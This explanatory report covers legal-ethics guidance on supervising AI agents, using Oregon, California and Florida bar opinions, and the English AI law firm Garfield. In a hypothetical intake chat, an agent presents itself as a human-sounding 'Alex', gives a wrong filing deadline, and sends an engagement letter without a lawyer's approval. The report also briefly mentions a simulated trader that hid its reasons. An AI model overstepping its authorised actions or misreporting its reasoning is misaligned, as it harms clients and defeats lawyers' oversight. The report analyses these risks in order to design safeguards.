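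Firms are still the better place to start, because a managing partner can require an automatic check before every filing, whereas a sanction applies to one lawyer after the damage is done. Sanctions on individuals would then matter most for anyone who bypassed the check or signed without reading. Florida's Supreme Court instead amended its rules in May 2026 to make filers verify that their authorities exist and are "accurately cited". The new wording is clearer than Rule 11 about what a lawyer must check, but a lawyer could satisfy much of it with software and still misunderstand every case in the brief.

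## Lawyers' duty to supervise agents that deal with clients

An agent that talks to clients sends its messages immediately, so a lawyer cannot check each one first, as they can with a court filing. Law firms mostly face this problem at intake, when someone seeking legal help first contacts them. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (Formal Opinion 2026-208, 2026) allows lawyers to use agents for intake, with conditions. The opinion is advisory, but a lawyer who breaks the rules it interprets can face discipline.

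### The rules behind the opinion

Each American state has its own professional rules for lawyers, mostly based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary body. Four duties matter most for agents:

- Competence (Rule 1.1) includes understanding the benefits and risks of the technology a lawyer uses.
- Confidentiality (Rule 1.6) stops a lawyer from revealing information about a client's case without informed consent, with some exceptions. Rule 1.18 gives similar protection to people who consult a firm but never become clients.
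- Supervision of lawyers (Rule 5.1) requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the rules.
- Supervision of non-lawyers (Rule 5.3) creates a similar duty for paralegals, other staff and outside services.

Under the last two of these Model Rules, supervisors are responsible for misconduct only if they ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

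In July 2024 the ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Lawyers "must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of an AI tool, as the D.C. Bar quotes the opinion, but they need not become experts. They also need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

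The law firm Akerman points out that agents became prominent only after Opinion 512, and the ABA does not appear to have issued a formal opinion on them by early December 2026. Its AI task force discussed agents in its final report, then passed its work to another part of the ABA, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026). *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a New York City Bar committee wants national AI rules written into the Model Rules.

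State bars have meanwhile issued their own guidelines. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the association's House of Delegates approved on 31 October, include one guideline on agents, one on vendors and automated systems, and one on AI that deals with the public.

### One conversation with an intake agent

Suppose a cyclist who was hit by a van in Portland three months ago opens a small injury firm's website at 11 p.m. and starts typing to its intake agent, whose goal is to sign up suitable clients. The Oregon State Bar uses a similar goal as its example and explains that the system might split the work among several agents. One would gather information, another would draft an engagement letter, and a third would update the firm's records.

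The agent introduces itself as "Alex from the intake team". The cyclist could reasonably think Alex is a person, and according to the opinion, more than one state bar considers this potentially misleading. The firm should have the agent identify itself as software.

Alex asks what happened, and the cyclist admits that she had no lights on. But the van's driver was also hurt and hired the firm last week. The firm now has information that the driver could use against her. A firm that receives such "disqualifying information" through a chatbot generally may not act against the person who provided it in the same dispute, so this firm might have to drop the driver.

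The bar advises lawyers to enter would-be clients into their conflict-checking system promptly. This would reveal the conflict, but only after the cyclist had told her story. A safer agent would ask for the names of everyone involved, search the firm's records, and ask about the accident only if it found no conflict. Checking first also matters under Rule 1.18, which sometimes lets a firm keep its existing client if the lawyer who received the information stays off the case, but only if that lawyer took reasonable measures to avoid learning more than necessary. That is hard to show if the agent began by asking for the whole story.

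The cyclist asks how long she has to sue. Alex replies that she has two years, the usual limit for injury claims in Oregon. But the van belonged to the city, and a claim against a public body generally requires notice within 180 days. She has about three months left to give notice, though she thinks she has 21 months to act. The bar warns lawyers not to let a chatbot attempt legal advice, because this could involve them in the unauthorised practice of law. It also tells them to review all the chatbot's communications so they can correct mistakes promptly. A disclaimer that the chat is not legal advice might help the firm, but it would not restore her claim if she missed the deadline.

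The cyclist then asks what her case is worth, and Alex tells her that people with similar injuries "usually get $50,000". Oregon lawyers must make sure that chatbots do not mislead people about the firm's expertise, experience or past results. The same care is sensible for fees, because if Alex offers to take the case for 25% of any compensation when the firm normally charges a third, the firm may have to honour the lower figure. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that the opinion does not address what happens in contract law if an agent quotes a fee, or whether consumer law makes the firm liable for misleading marketing.

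At 11.20 Alex emails the cyclist an engagement letter to advance its goal. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the letter could create one before any lawyer knows her name. The firm would then owe her competent and diligent work, including attention to the 180-day deadline.

To address this risk, the bar recommends clear disclaimers and an automatic notice to a responsible lawyer. The lawyer or trained staff should then promptly determine whether a lawyer-client relationship exists, what duties the firm has, and whether to take the case or tell the person that it won't. Disclaimers are the weakest of these measures, because someone who receives a letter beginning "We are pleased to represent you" will probably believe that the firm represents them.

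The cyclist had also mentioned that she was barely sleeping and taking strong painkillers. Lawyers may not solicit people whose condition prevents them from making a reasonable decision about hiring a lawyer, and an agent may miss signs that a person would notice. The bar therefore wants a lawyer to interview each prospective client before going ahead.

The opinion's most useful safeguard is one of its more tentative ones. The bar considers it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions, such as drafting and sending an email, but does not explicitly require it. If a lawyer had to be woken at 11 p.m. to approve every chat reply, the firm would have little reason to keep the chat open overnight. But the engagement letter could easily have waited until morning for a lawyer to approve it.

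### Supervising the provider or the agent

Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise non-lawyers, and a firm could treat its agent as one. NWSidebar explains that Oregon instead has lawyers supervise the company that provides the agent. The lawyer should look into the provider's credentials, security and hiring practices, and may need a confidentiality agreement. The lawyer must also consider other companies whose software the product relies on, because what a client tells the agent may reach them too.

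The bar does not explain this choice, but the rule's history probably helps explain it. In 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from non-lawyer "assistants" to non-lawyer "assistance" and made clear that the rule covers outside services such as online document storage. A lawyer who uses such a service supervises the company that provides it rather than the server. Unlike an AI agent, a company can also answer questions, sign a contract and pay damages.

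Other states compare AI more directly to an assistant. Florida lawyers must review AI's work whenever they would have to review a paralegal's, according to RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Alabama State Bar also treats AI much like a non-lawyer assistant, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama’s New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026). California's ethics committee instead bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on competence, in a footnote to the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

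The comparison between an AI agent and a human assistant is easy to apply but can mislead. The ABA's Formal Opinion 506 (2023) lets trained human staff collect a prospective client's details, run an initial conflict check and obtain a signature on the fee agreement, provided the prospective client can always speak to a lawyer. A paralegal who has learned not to discuss deadlines will probably remember next month, but an agent may behave differently after a model update.

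Supervising the provider does not prevent the firm itself from setting up the agent badly, for example by telling it to sign up as many clients as possible. A firm that builds its own agent has no intake provider to supervise, and the developer of the underlying model is unlikely to discuss its hiring practices with a small firm. Oregon partly addresses these problems by recommending that a lawyer approve the agent's actions, whoever built it. California's approach is simpler because the duty of competence covers the provider, the settings and the agent's behaviour together.

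### Whether lawyers can check familiar tools less

ABA Opinion 512 suggests that a lawyer may need to check less when using a tool designed for legal work, particularly if experience gives good reason to trust it. Mississippi adopted the opinion word for word. Litigator Tracker's *AI Professional Ethics* reports criticism that both opinions give inadequate guidance on verification.

The allowance is defensible because a lawyer who had to check every result equally would save little time with a reliable tool and have less attention for the doubtful results. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer tests a tool on a small set of contracts by reading them in full, then relies on its summaries of the rest. This at least measures the tool's accuracy before the lawyer trusts it.

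Ordinary experience is much weaker evidence than such a test. A lawyer who uses a tool for a year without noticing a mistake may simply not have looked, and familiarity can itself encourage automation bias. Even careful checks reveal less than they seem to. Suppose a lawyer reads 50 of the intake agent's conversations and finds nothing wrong. If 5.8% of conversations contained a serious error, the chance of such a clean sample would still be

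(1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 5%

The lawyer therefore cannot confidently rule out an error rate of nearly 6%, or about 23 bad conversations a month at a firm that has 400.

A model update also makes past experience less relevant. California therefore expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically, and also when they use it for a new task. The ABA's allowance is reasonable if "experience" means a recent test of the same version on the same kind of work. It should be even narrower for client intake, because a lawyer can find a mistake in a contract summary later, whereas the cyclist read that she had two years before any lawyer had checked the message.

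### California's guidance and proposed rules

California has gone further than Oregon in describing what agents may not do alone. In August 2025, its Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider adding its AI guidance to the professional rules and issuing further guidance on agents, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026).

The bar's trustees approved new guidance in May 2026. It names client intake as a task agents can perform, but lawyers may not let them give legal advice, make substantive legal decisions or otherwise represent anyone without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer. Agents also may not send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review. Lawyers must add controls as an agent becomes more autonomous. The guidance also warns of bias when AI screens clients. For example,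 an intake agent could turn away more people who write in poor English.

The rule changes are still proposals. A March draft of a comment on Rule 1.1 would have made lawyers "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. The ethics committee replaced this wording in June after receiving comments. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have lawyers exercise judgement over all aspects of using technology, including inputs and outputs, and verify the authorities they cite. Other changes would require managers to make reasonable efforts to set policies on AI, and lawyers to instruct their non-lawyer staff on using it. The proposals are open for comment again until 12 January 2027, according to the State Bar's *Public Comment*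 page.

In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) objects that the proposed rules never mention agents, although the court had asked about them. He works for Steno, a company that sells services to litigators. He argues that a lawyer who checks only an agent's final document may miss errors in the steps behind it, but that checking every step means redoing the work. He also asks who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs overnight. One outcome he describes is an exception for agents, under which thoroughly checking the final output would be enough.

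The June wording weakens part of this objection because it no longer requires verification of "any output", and the guidance discusses agents at length. But the guidance explains lawyers' duties and is not a rule. The proposed change to Rule 5.3 covers how human staff use AI, so it does not settle who supervises an agent that works without them. Stephens's exception would not work for intake either, because the person reads each reply during the conversation, so there is no final output to verify first.

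A new state law, Senate Bill 574, will take effect on 1 January 2027, before the rules do. It prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI but doesn't define "delegate" or "the practice of law", according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026). A court could reasonably find that an agent practised law when it told the cyclist how long she had to sue, but did clerical work when it asked for her phone number. Quoting a fee or declining her case is harder to classify. The law also makes firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' sanctionable violations, according to Benesch's *California’s New AI Law* (2026).

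Under the new law, lawyers may enter confidential information into an AI system only if access is limited to the lawyer and authorised people with a duty of confidentiality. This rule may not cover an intake chat itself, because the would-be client usually types the information rather than the lawyer. It would probably apply if the firm then pasted the transcript into another AI tool.

### Reviewing the agent's words or limiting its actions

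An article in the National Law Review in May 2026 contrasts two ways to supervise an agent. A lawyer "in the loop" reviews what the agent has produced. Before the agent starts, a lawyer "at the helm" decides what it may do, and then uses records of the agent's decisions to show that it stayed within those limits. The second approach is close to what the Financial Stability Board calls "human in command".

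Under an advisory opinion proposed at the Florida Bar, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement, according to Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. The proposal also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with AI or when an agent is recording them. A committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

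The cyclist's conversation shows where each approach fails if a firm uses it alone.

| Point in the conversation | A lawyer reads the transcript at 9 a.m. | The firm limits the agent beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Her story reveals a conflict | Too late, because the firm already has it | A name search comes first, but fails if she does not know the driver's name |
| She asks how long she has to sue | The lawyer can correct the answer, if she sees the correction | The agent declines, but may still answer "So there's no rush?" |
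| She mentions a city logo on the van | An experienced lawyer spots the 180-day deadline | No limit covers this, and the agent turns her away because her injuries are minor |
| The agent decides to send an engagement letter | Too late, because she has received it | The agent has no permission to send one |

Review comes too late when the harm is immediate, and limits don't cover situations that nobody foresaw. Limits on actions, such as blocking outgoing letters, are also much easier to enforce than limits on what the agent says. Software can check whether the agent is trying to send an email, but a person or another program has to interpret each reply to enforce a rule like "no legal advice".

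A log of messages and attempted actions shows what the agent did, but the agent's explanation of why it turned the cyclist away may be wrong, as with the simulated trader that hid its reasons. So a firm should keep the transcript even if the agent also writes a summary.

A small firm can combine the two approaches. If it has 400 conversations a month and reviewing each transcript takes six minutes, the total is 40 hours, or about a quarter of one person's time. A bank whose agent closes 2,000 alerts a day cannot do this. The review should include conversations in which the agent turned someone away, because those people have no further contact with the firm and may assume they have no case. The firm could also have the agent send an urgent notice whenever someone mentions a public body or an approaching deadline, and give every caller the same brief warning that some deadlines are short.

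### What firms and insurers do

Most of the internal rules that firms have publicly described cover which tools lawyers may use and who checks the finished work. Butler Snow, for example, required written permission to use AI for research long before its lawyers filed invented citations. Alabama's guidance has led to similar advice that firms write an AI policy, name people to evaluate and approve tools, and have a lawyer independently review work before it reaches a client. For agents, the National Law Review recommends documented human checkpoints and regular audits, including audits of which internal data an agent can access.

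Approving an intake agent once does little to control it, because its permissions may change later. A firm would also need to name who can change the agent's instructions, who receives its overnight notices, and who can switch it off. This would answer Stephens's question about the supervising lawyer, who could be the person named for that night.

According to the D.C. Bar, 46% of firms in a survey by the legal software company 8am cited data security as a significant barrier to adopting AI, 42% cited ethical issues and 39% cited a lack of trust in the results. The survey covered AI in general, so it does not show how many firms let agents talk to clients or what approvals those firms require.

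Insurers' advice also seems to focus on data. Oregon's Professional Liability Fund, which provides the malpractice cover that the state's lawyers in private practice must carry, advises them to use only closed-system AI tools, according to Legal AI Governance. These tools keep a firm's information separate from other users'. This helps protect the cyclist's story, but a closed system can still give her the wrong deadline. The fund's basic policy covers $300,000, plus $75,000 for the costs of handling a claim. If her lost case was worth $500,000, the firm could owe her far more than that policy would pay.

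## Garfield: an English law firm whose casework is done by AI

Garfield is an English law firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its software does most of the casework, from the first demand for payment to the papers for a court hearing. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded the firm with the quantum physicist Daniel Long after helping his plumber brother-in-law chase customers who hadn't paid.

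### From an unpaid invoice to a hearing

Suppose a property company owes a decorator £3,000. Young explains the stages of such a case in Garfield AI's podcast *Litigating AI*, and Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* adds some details.

1. **Invoice.** The decorator uploads the invoice and any written contract. The software checks that the claim is small enough and within the time limit, which is normally six years, and works out the interest. It also looks up the company in the public register to see whether it is solvent.
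2. **Demand.** He chooses a polite reminder for £2 or a "letter before action", the formal warning that comes before a court claim, for £7.50. The software drafts the letter, he checks the facts, and the software sends it.
3. **Reply.** If the company disputes the debt, the software assesses its reasons, asks the decorator for any missing information and drafts a response.
4. **Claim.** The software drafts the claim form and the particulars, which set out the facts. Once he has approved them and paid, it files them with the court electronically.
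5. **Outcome.** The company may pay, admit the debt and ask for more time, defend the claim or ignore it. If it ignores the claim, the software helps him apply for default judgment, which he can win without a hearing.
6. **Hearing.** If the company defends the claim, the software guides him through compulsory mediation by telephone. It then prepares the bundle of documents for the judge and a written summary of his argument. He or a barrister has to argue the case in person.

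Young and Long explain in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law* that language models read the documents and draft the text, but ordinary code with fixed rules controls which steps the models can take. This code also checks the £10,000 limit and the time limit. Like Singapore's runtime checks, it always gives the same answer for the same facts. But a model extracts those facts from the documents. If it misreads a 2019 invoice as one from 2021, the code will let an expired claim through unless the decorator notices the wrong date on his screen.

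### What the regulator required

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, authorised Garfield in May 2025 after an eight-month review. In its statement, the SRA describes these safeguards:

- The system takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- It cannot propose case law.
- The firm has processes to check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest, with closer oversight of claims during the launch.
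- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong.
- The firm carries the minimum insurance that every regulated law firm needs.

The client and the solicitor can catch different errors. The decorator knows whether the company has already paid him £1,000 in cash, which a solicitor could not tell from the invoice. He may not realise that he is suing the wrong company in a group, which a solicitor might spot. His approval is therefore a poor substitute for legal review. He also wants the money, so he has less reason to look for mistakes in his own favour.

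The ban on case law hardly limits Garfield's work because small debt claims mostly depend on facts. The ban should prevent invented citations like those in *Mata* and *Ayinde*, but not missing facts or weak arguments.

### Results so far

The firm told the Law Gazette that by June 2026 its clients had started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes the £500,000 as "recovered or resolved", which could include debts that clients settled for less. The claims ranged from £30 to £10,000, and almost all settled before a hearing, according to Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026). The amount recovered is still tiny compared with the £6 billion or more of small debts that Young says go uncollected in England each year.

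Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026. A freelancer, Tamires Camal Taquidir, claimed £7,000 in fees from a hospitality business. The business hired a solicitor and a barrister and counterclaimed. Garfield prepared her case and hired a junior barrister shortly before the three-hour hearing. The court awarded her the £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. She paid Garfield about £400, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). The judgment is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the win was due to the written work and how much to the barrister.

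In autumn 2025, a television programme compared Garfield with a trainee solicitor. Each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took under ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know which documents were whose, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information. She thought a judge "would have to ask quite a few questions" about Garfield's. This was a single test, but omissions were also common in the benchmarks of legal work.

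Young personally checked every output at first, but told the Law Gazette that he could not keep doing so if the system became widely used. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. In autumn 2025 he was still checking each document before it went out, according to Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*. As of early December 2026, Garfield does not appear to have announced a move to sampling.

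There also appear to be no public figures on complaints or on how many documents Young had to correct. Figures on corrections would be especially useful because they would show how much his checking achieves and which documents need it most.

### Mazur: who conducts a lawsuit

The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it a crime to "carry on the conduct of litigation" without authorisation. *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* tested what that means for a law firm's unqualified staff. The case began as a debt claim for about £50,000 in legal fees. Skelton (2026) explains in *A sigh of relief* that the head of commercial litigation at the firm pursuing the debt had signed the particulars of claim without holding a practising certificate.

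On 16 September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The ruling alarmed firms that had long let experienced staff run routine cases.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026. According to the official summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing, controlling and being responsible for them. A paralegal may therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, but the solicitor carries on the litigation and must supervise properly.

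The judges left the details of supervision to regulators but gave some guidance. Some work needs a solicitor's approval before it goes ahead. For routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample of the results may be enough. Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026) reports that the court also accepted the way law centres work, with up to five unauthorised staff for each authorised person.

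An offence is still possible if the solicitor is responsible only on paper. LexisNexis' *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) highlights a warning from Lady Justice Andrews, one of the three judges, about cases that an unauthorised person is really running.

### Whether software can do the same tasks

After the High Court ruling, Young argued that Garfield was safe because software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. That is probably right, but it leaves open who does conduct the litigation. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI* reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, thought it "unresolved" whether AI could make key decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person made them.

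The appeal decision gives Garfield a better argument, which is that Young carries on the litigation and the software performs tasks for him. If a paralegal can file a claim on a solicitor's behalf, it would be odd to forbid software from doing so under equally good supervision. But the court was considering human staff, and no court appears to have applied its reasoning to AI.

The argument also depends on having a solicitor. The Court of Appeal confirmed that people representing themselves cannot delegate the conduct of litigation to an unauthorised third party. The decorator can use a chatbot to draft a claim and then file it himself, but a technology company that took responsibility for filing thousands of decorators' claims, with no authorised person in charge, could be committing an offence.

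The court did not settle exactly which tasks count. The table applies its summary to Garfield's work.

| Step | Does it count as conducting litigation? |
|---|---|
| Advise on the claim and send the demand letter | Probably not |
| Write to the debtor during the case | Probably not |
| Sign the statement that the facts are true | Probably not |
| Issue the claim form | Yes |
| Formally serve the claim on the debtor | Yes |
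| Apply for default judgment | Unsettled, but probably yes |
| Gather evidence for the hearing | Probably not |

These categories are a poor guide to where a solicitor's attention is most useful. The advice and the demand letter involve much more judgement than issuing a claim, which takes a few clicks. Signing the statement of truth probably isn't conducting litigation, but the decorator should still sign it himself, because anyone who signs without honestly believing the facts can face contempt proceedings.

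Young has said that much of Garfield's work falls outside "the regulatory framework" because most debts settle before a claim. Work done before a claim does fall outside the criminal offence, but the firm's other duties still apply to it. The SRA makes Garfield's solicitors responsible for all the system's outputs, including a £2 reminder.

### What counts as enough supervision

An authorised person therefore probably does not have to take each formal step personally, but must control how the software takes it. The SRA's *Effective supervision*, revised in June 2026, lets solicitors direct cases through a standard process if staff refer anything unusual to them. Garfield's fixed rules fit this description well because they are based on Young's knowledge of procedure. Ensuring that the software detects unusual cases is harder.

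In one of the SRA's fictional examples, twelve paralegals at a claims firm follow a process map, and some keep sending identical letters without considering the recipients' replies. Their part-time supervisor rarely looks at the cases unless someone asks a question. The firm is fined £30,000. A badly designed AI system could make the same mistake in every case without referring any questions to the supervisor.

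The guidance allows firms to review only a small sample of low-risk, standardised work, provided the sample includes work that nobody has flagged. It does not allow this for high-risk work, even when there is too much to review in full. For AI, it requires "appropriate human review" and an authorised individual with ultimate responsibility, but does not specify how many documents that person must read.

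### Other firms, and the route in Arizona

In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, to work on immigration. *UK's SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms* (Thomas, 2026) describes both firms as delivering legal services through AI and finds no similar approach elsewhere in the world. But LawFairy turns the law into fixed decision paths and does not use generative AI, according to Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*. A supervisor can therefore test it much more thoroughly than a system that uses generative AI.

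Keith, a firm for people buying and selling homes, uses technology closer to Garfield's. It planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026 with a network of AI agents and aimed to automate 80% of the work. Its regulator is the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, not the SRA. Qualified staff check the work at set points, according to The Legal AI Index's *Keith*.

Where American states have loosened their rules on law firms, they have mostly changed who may own one. Since 2021, Arizona has licensed "alternative business structures", which non-lawyers can own or invest in. Each needs a compliance lawyer, a role similar to Young's as Garfield's compliance officer. The licence does not let software or unqualified staff practise law, so lawyers must still answer for the legal work.

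The larger difference is that in England anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, so an unlicensed company could offer Garfield's first two stages. In most American states, advising the decorator on his claim would count as practising law, which is reserved for lawyers. Bridget McCormack, who runs the American Arbitration Association, said in 2025 that she did not know of any US jurisdiction ready to approve a service like Garfield.

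### How much checking a £7.50 letter can pay for

The trainee's time is charged at £225 an hour, so £7.50 pays for two minutes of work, and the £2 charged for a reminder pays for 32 seconds. Two minutes might be enough to compare a letter with an invoice, but not to read a contract and a chain of emails.

Garfield can check everything at its present size. Six hundred claims in about 13 months is roughly two new claims per working day. At 100 times that volume, reviewing three documents per claim for five minutes each would take about 55 hours a day and cost about £56 per claim at the trainee's rate. Young has said he would hire more solicitors if necessary, but the firm would then have to raise its prices, accept lower profits or check less.

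Checking less could be reasonable if Garfield chooses carefully what to skip. Young estimates that letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution 70% to 80% of the time. If a solicitor checked only a sample of those letters but read every claim form, the solicitor would read at most about 300 claim forms for every 1,000 letters.

Requests for default judgment deserve a full check even though they look routine. If the debtor never replies, the solicitor may be the only person besides the client who could notice a mistake before judgment. Young says defended claims take the most time to check, although debtors defend only about 2% to 5% of cases. In those cases, the opponent and the judge also look for errors, as the opposing lawyers did in the cases with invented citations.

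### Cheap claims and the people who receive them

Garfield gives creditors a cheaper way to pursue small debts. The winner of a small claim usually cannot recover a lawyer's full fees from the loser, so hiring a lawyer to pursue £3,000 often makes no financial sense. One of Garfield's users recovered about £7,000 with a £7.50 letter and four minutes' work. Garfield also tries to keep its fees within the amounts that courts order losing debtors to repay.

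But the cost of a lawyer discourages weak claims as well as good ones. If a letter demanding £500 costs £225, it is worth sending only when the chance of payment is above 45%. At £7.50, the chance need only be above 1.5%. A business could profitably demand payment of invoices it had little hope of defending in court. Some of Garfield's users already send it every invoice that has been overdue for a certain length of time, and others have gone back through six years of old debts.

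The high rate of payment does not show that the demands were correct. Some people will pay £200 they do not owe because they are afraid of going to court. Others will ignore a letter from an AI system because they think it is a scam. If they also ignore the court claim, they can end up with a judgment against them. Unless they pay within a month, the judgment stays on a public register for six years and makes it harder for them to borrow.

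Young argues, plausibly, that Garfield helps defendants too, because they receive properly presented claims instead of confused ones from people without lawyers. In *AI, litigants in person and the rise of 'legal spam'* (2026), the law firm DWF complains that AI is increasing the number of unmeritorious claims from people representing themselves. Garfield at least rejects claims that are too old or of the wrong type, and its solicitors owe duties to the court that a general chatbot does not. DWF's complaint is about claims brought without lawyers, so it is not evidence that Garfield's claims are weak.

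Still, the debtor has no say in what the client approves. Garfield's letters disclose that it is an AI system, but a debtor who has already paid also needs an easy way to reach a person. In 2025 Young was planning automated texts and phone calls, with controls to stop them from becoming a nuisance. A sensible control would stop all automated contact as soon as a debtor disputes the debt, until a solicitor has read the reply.
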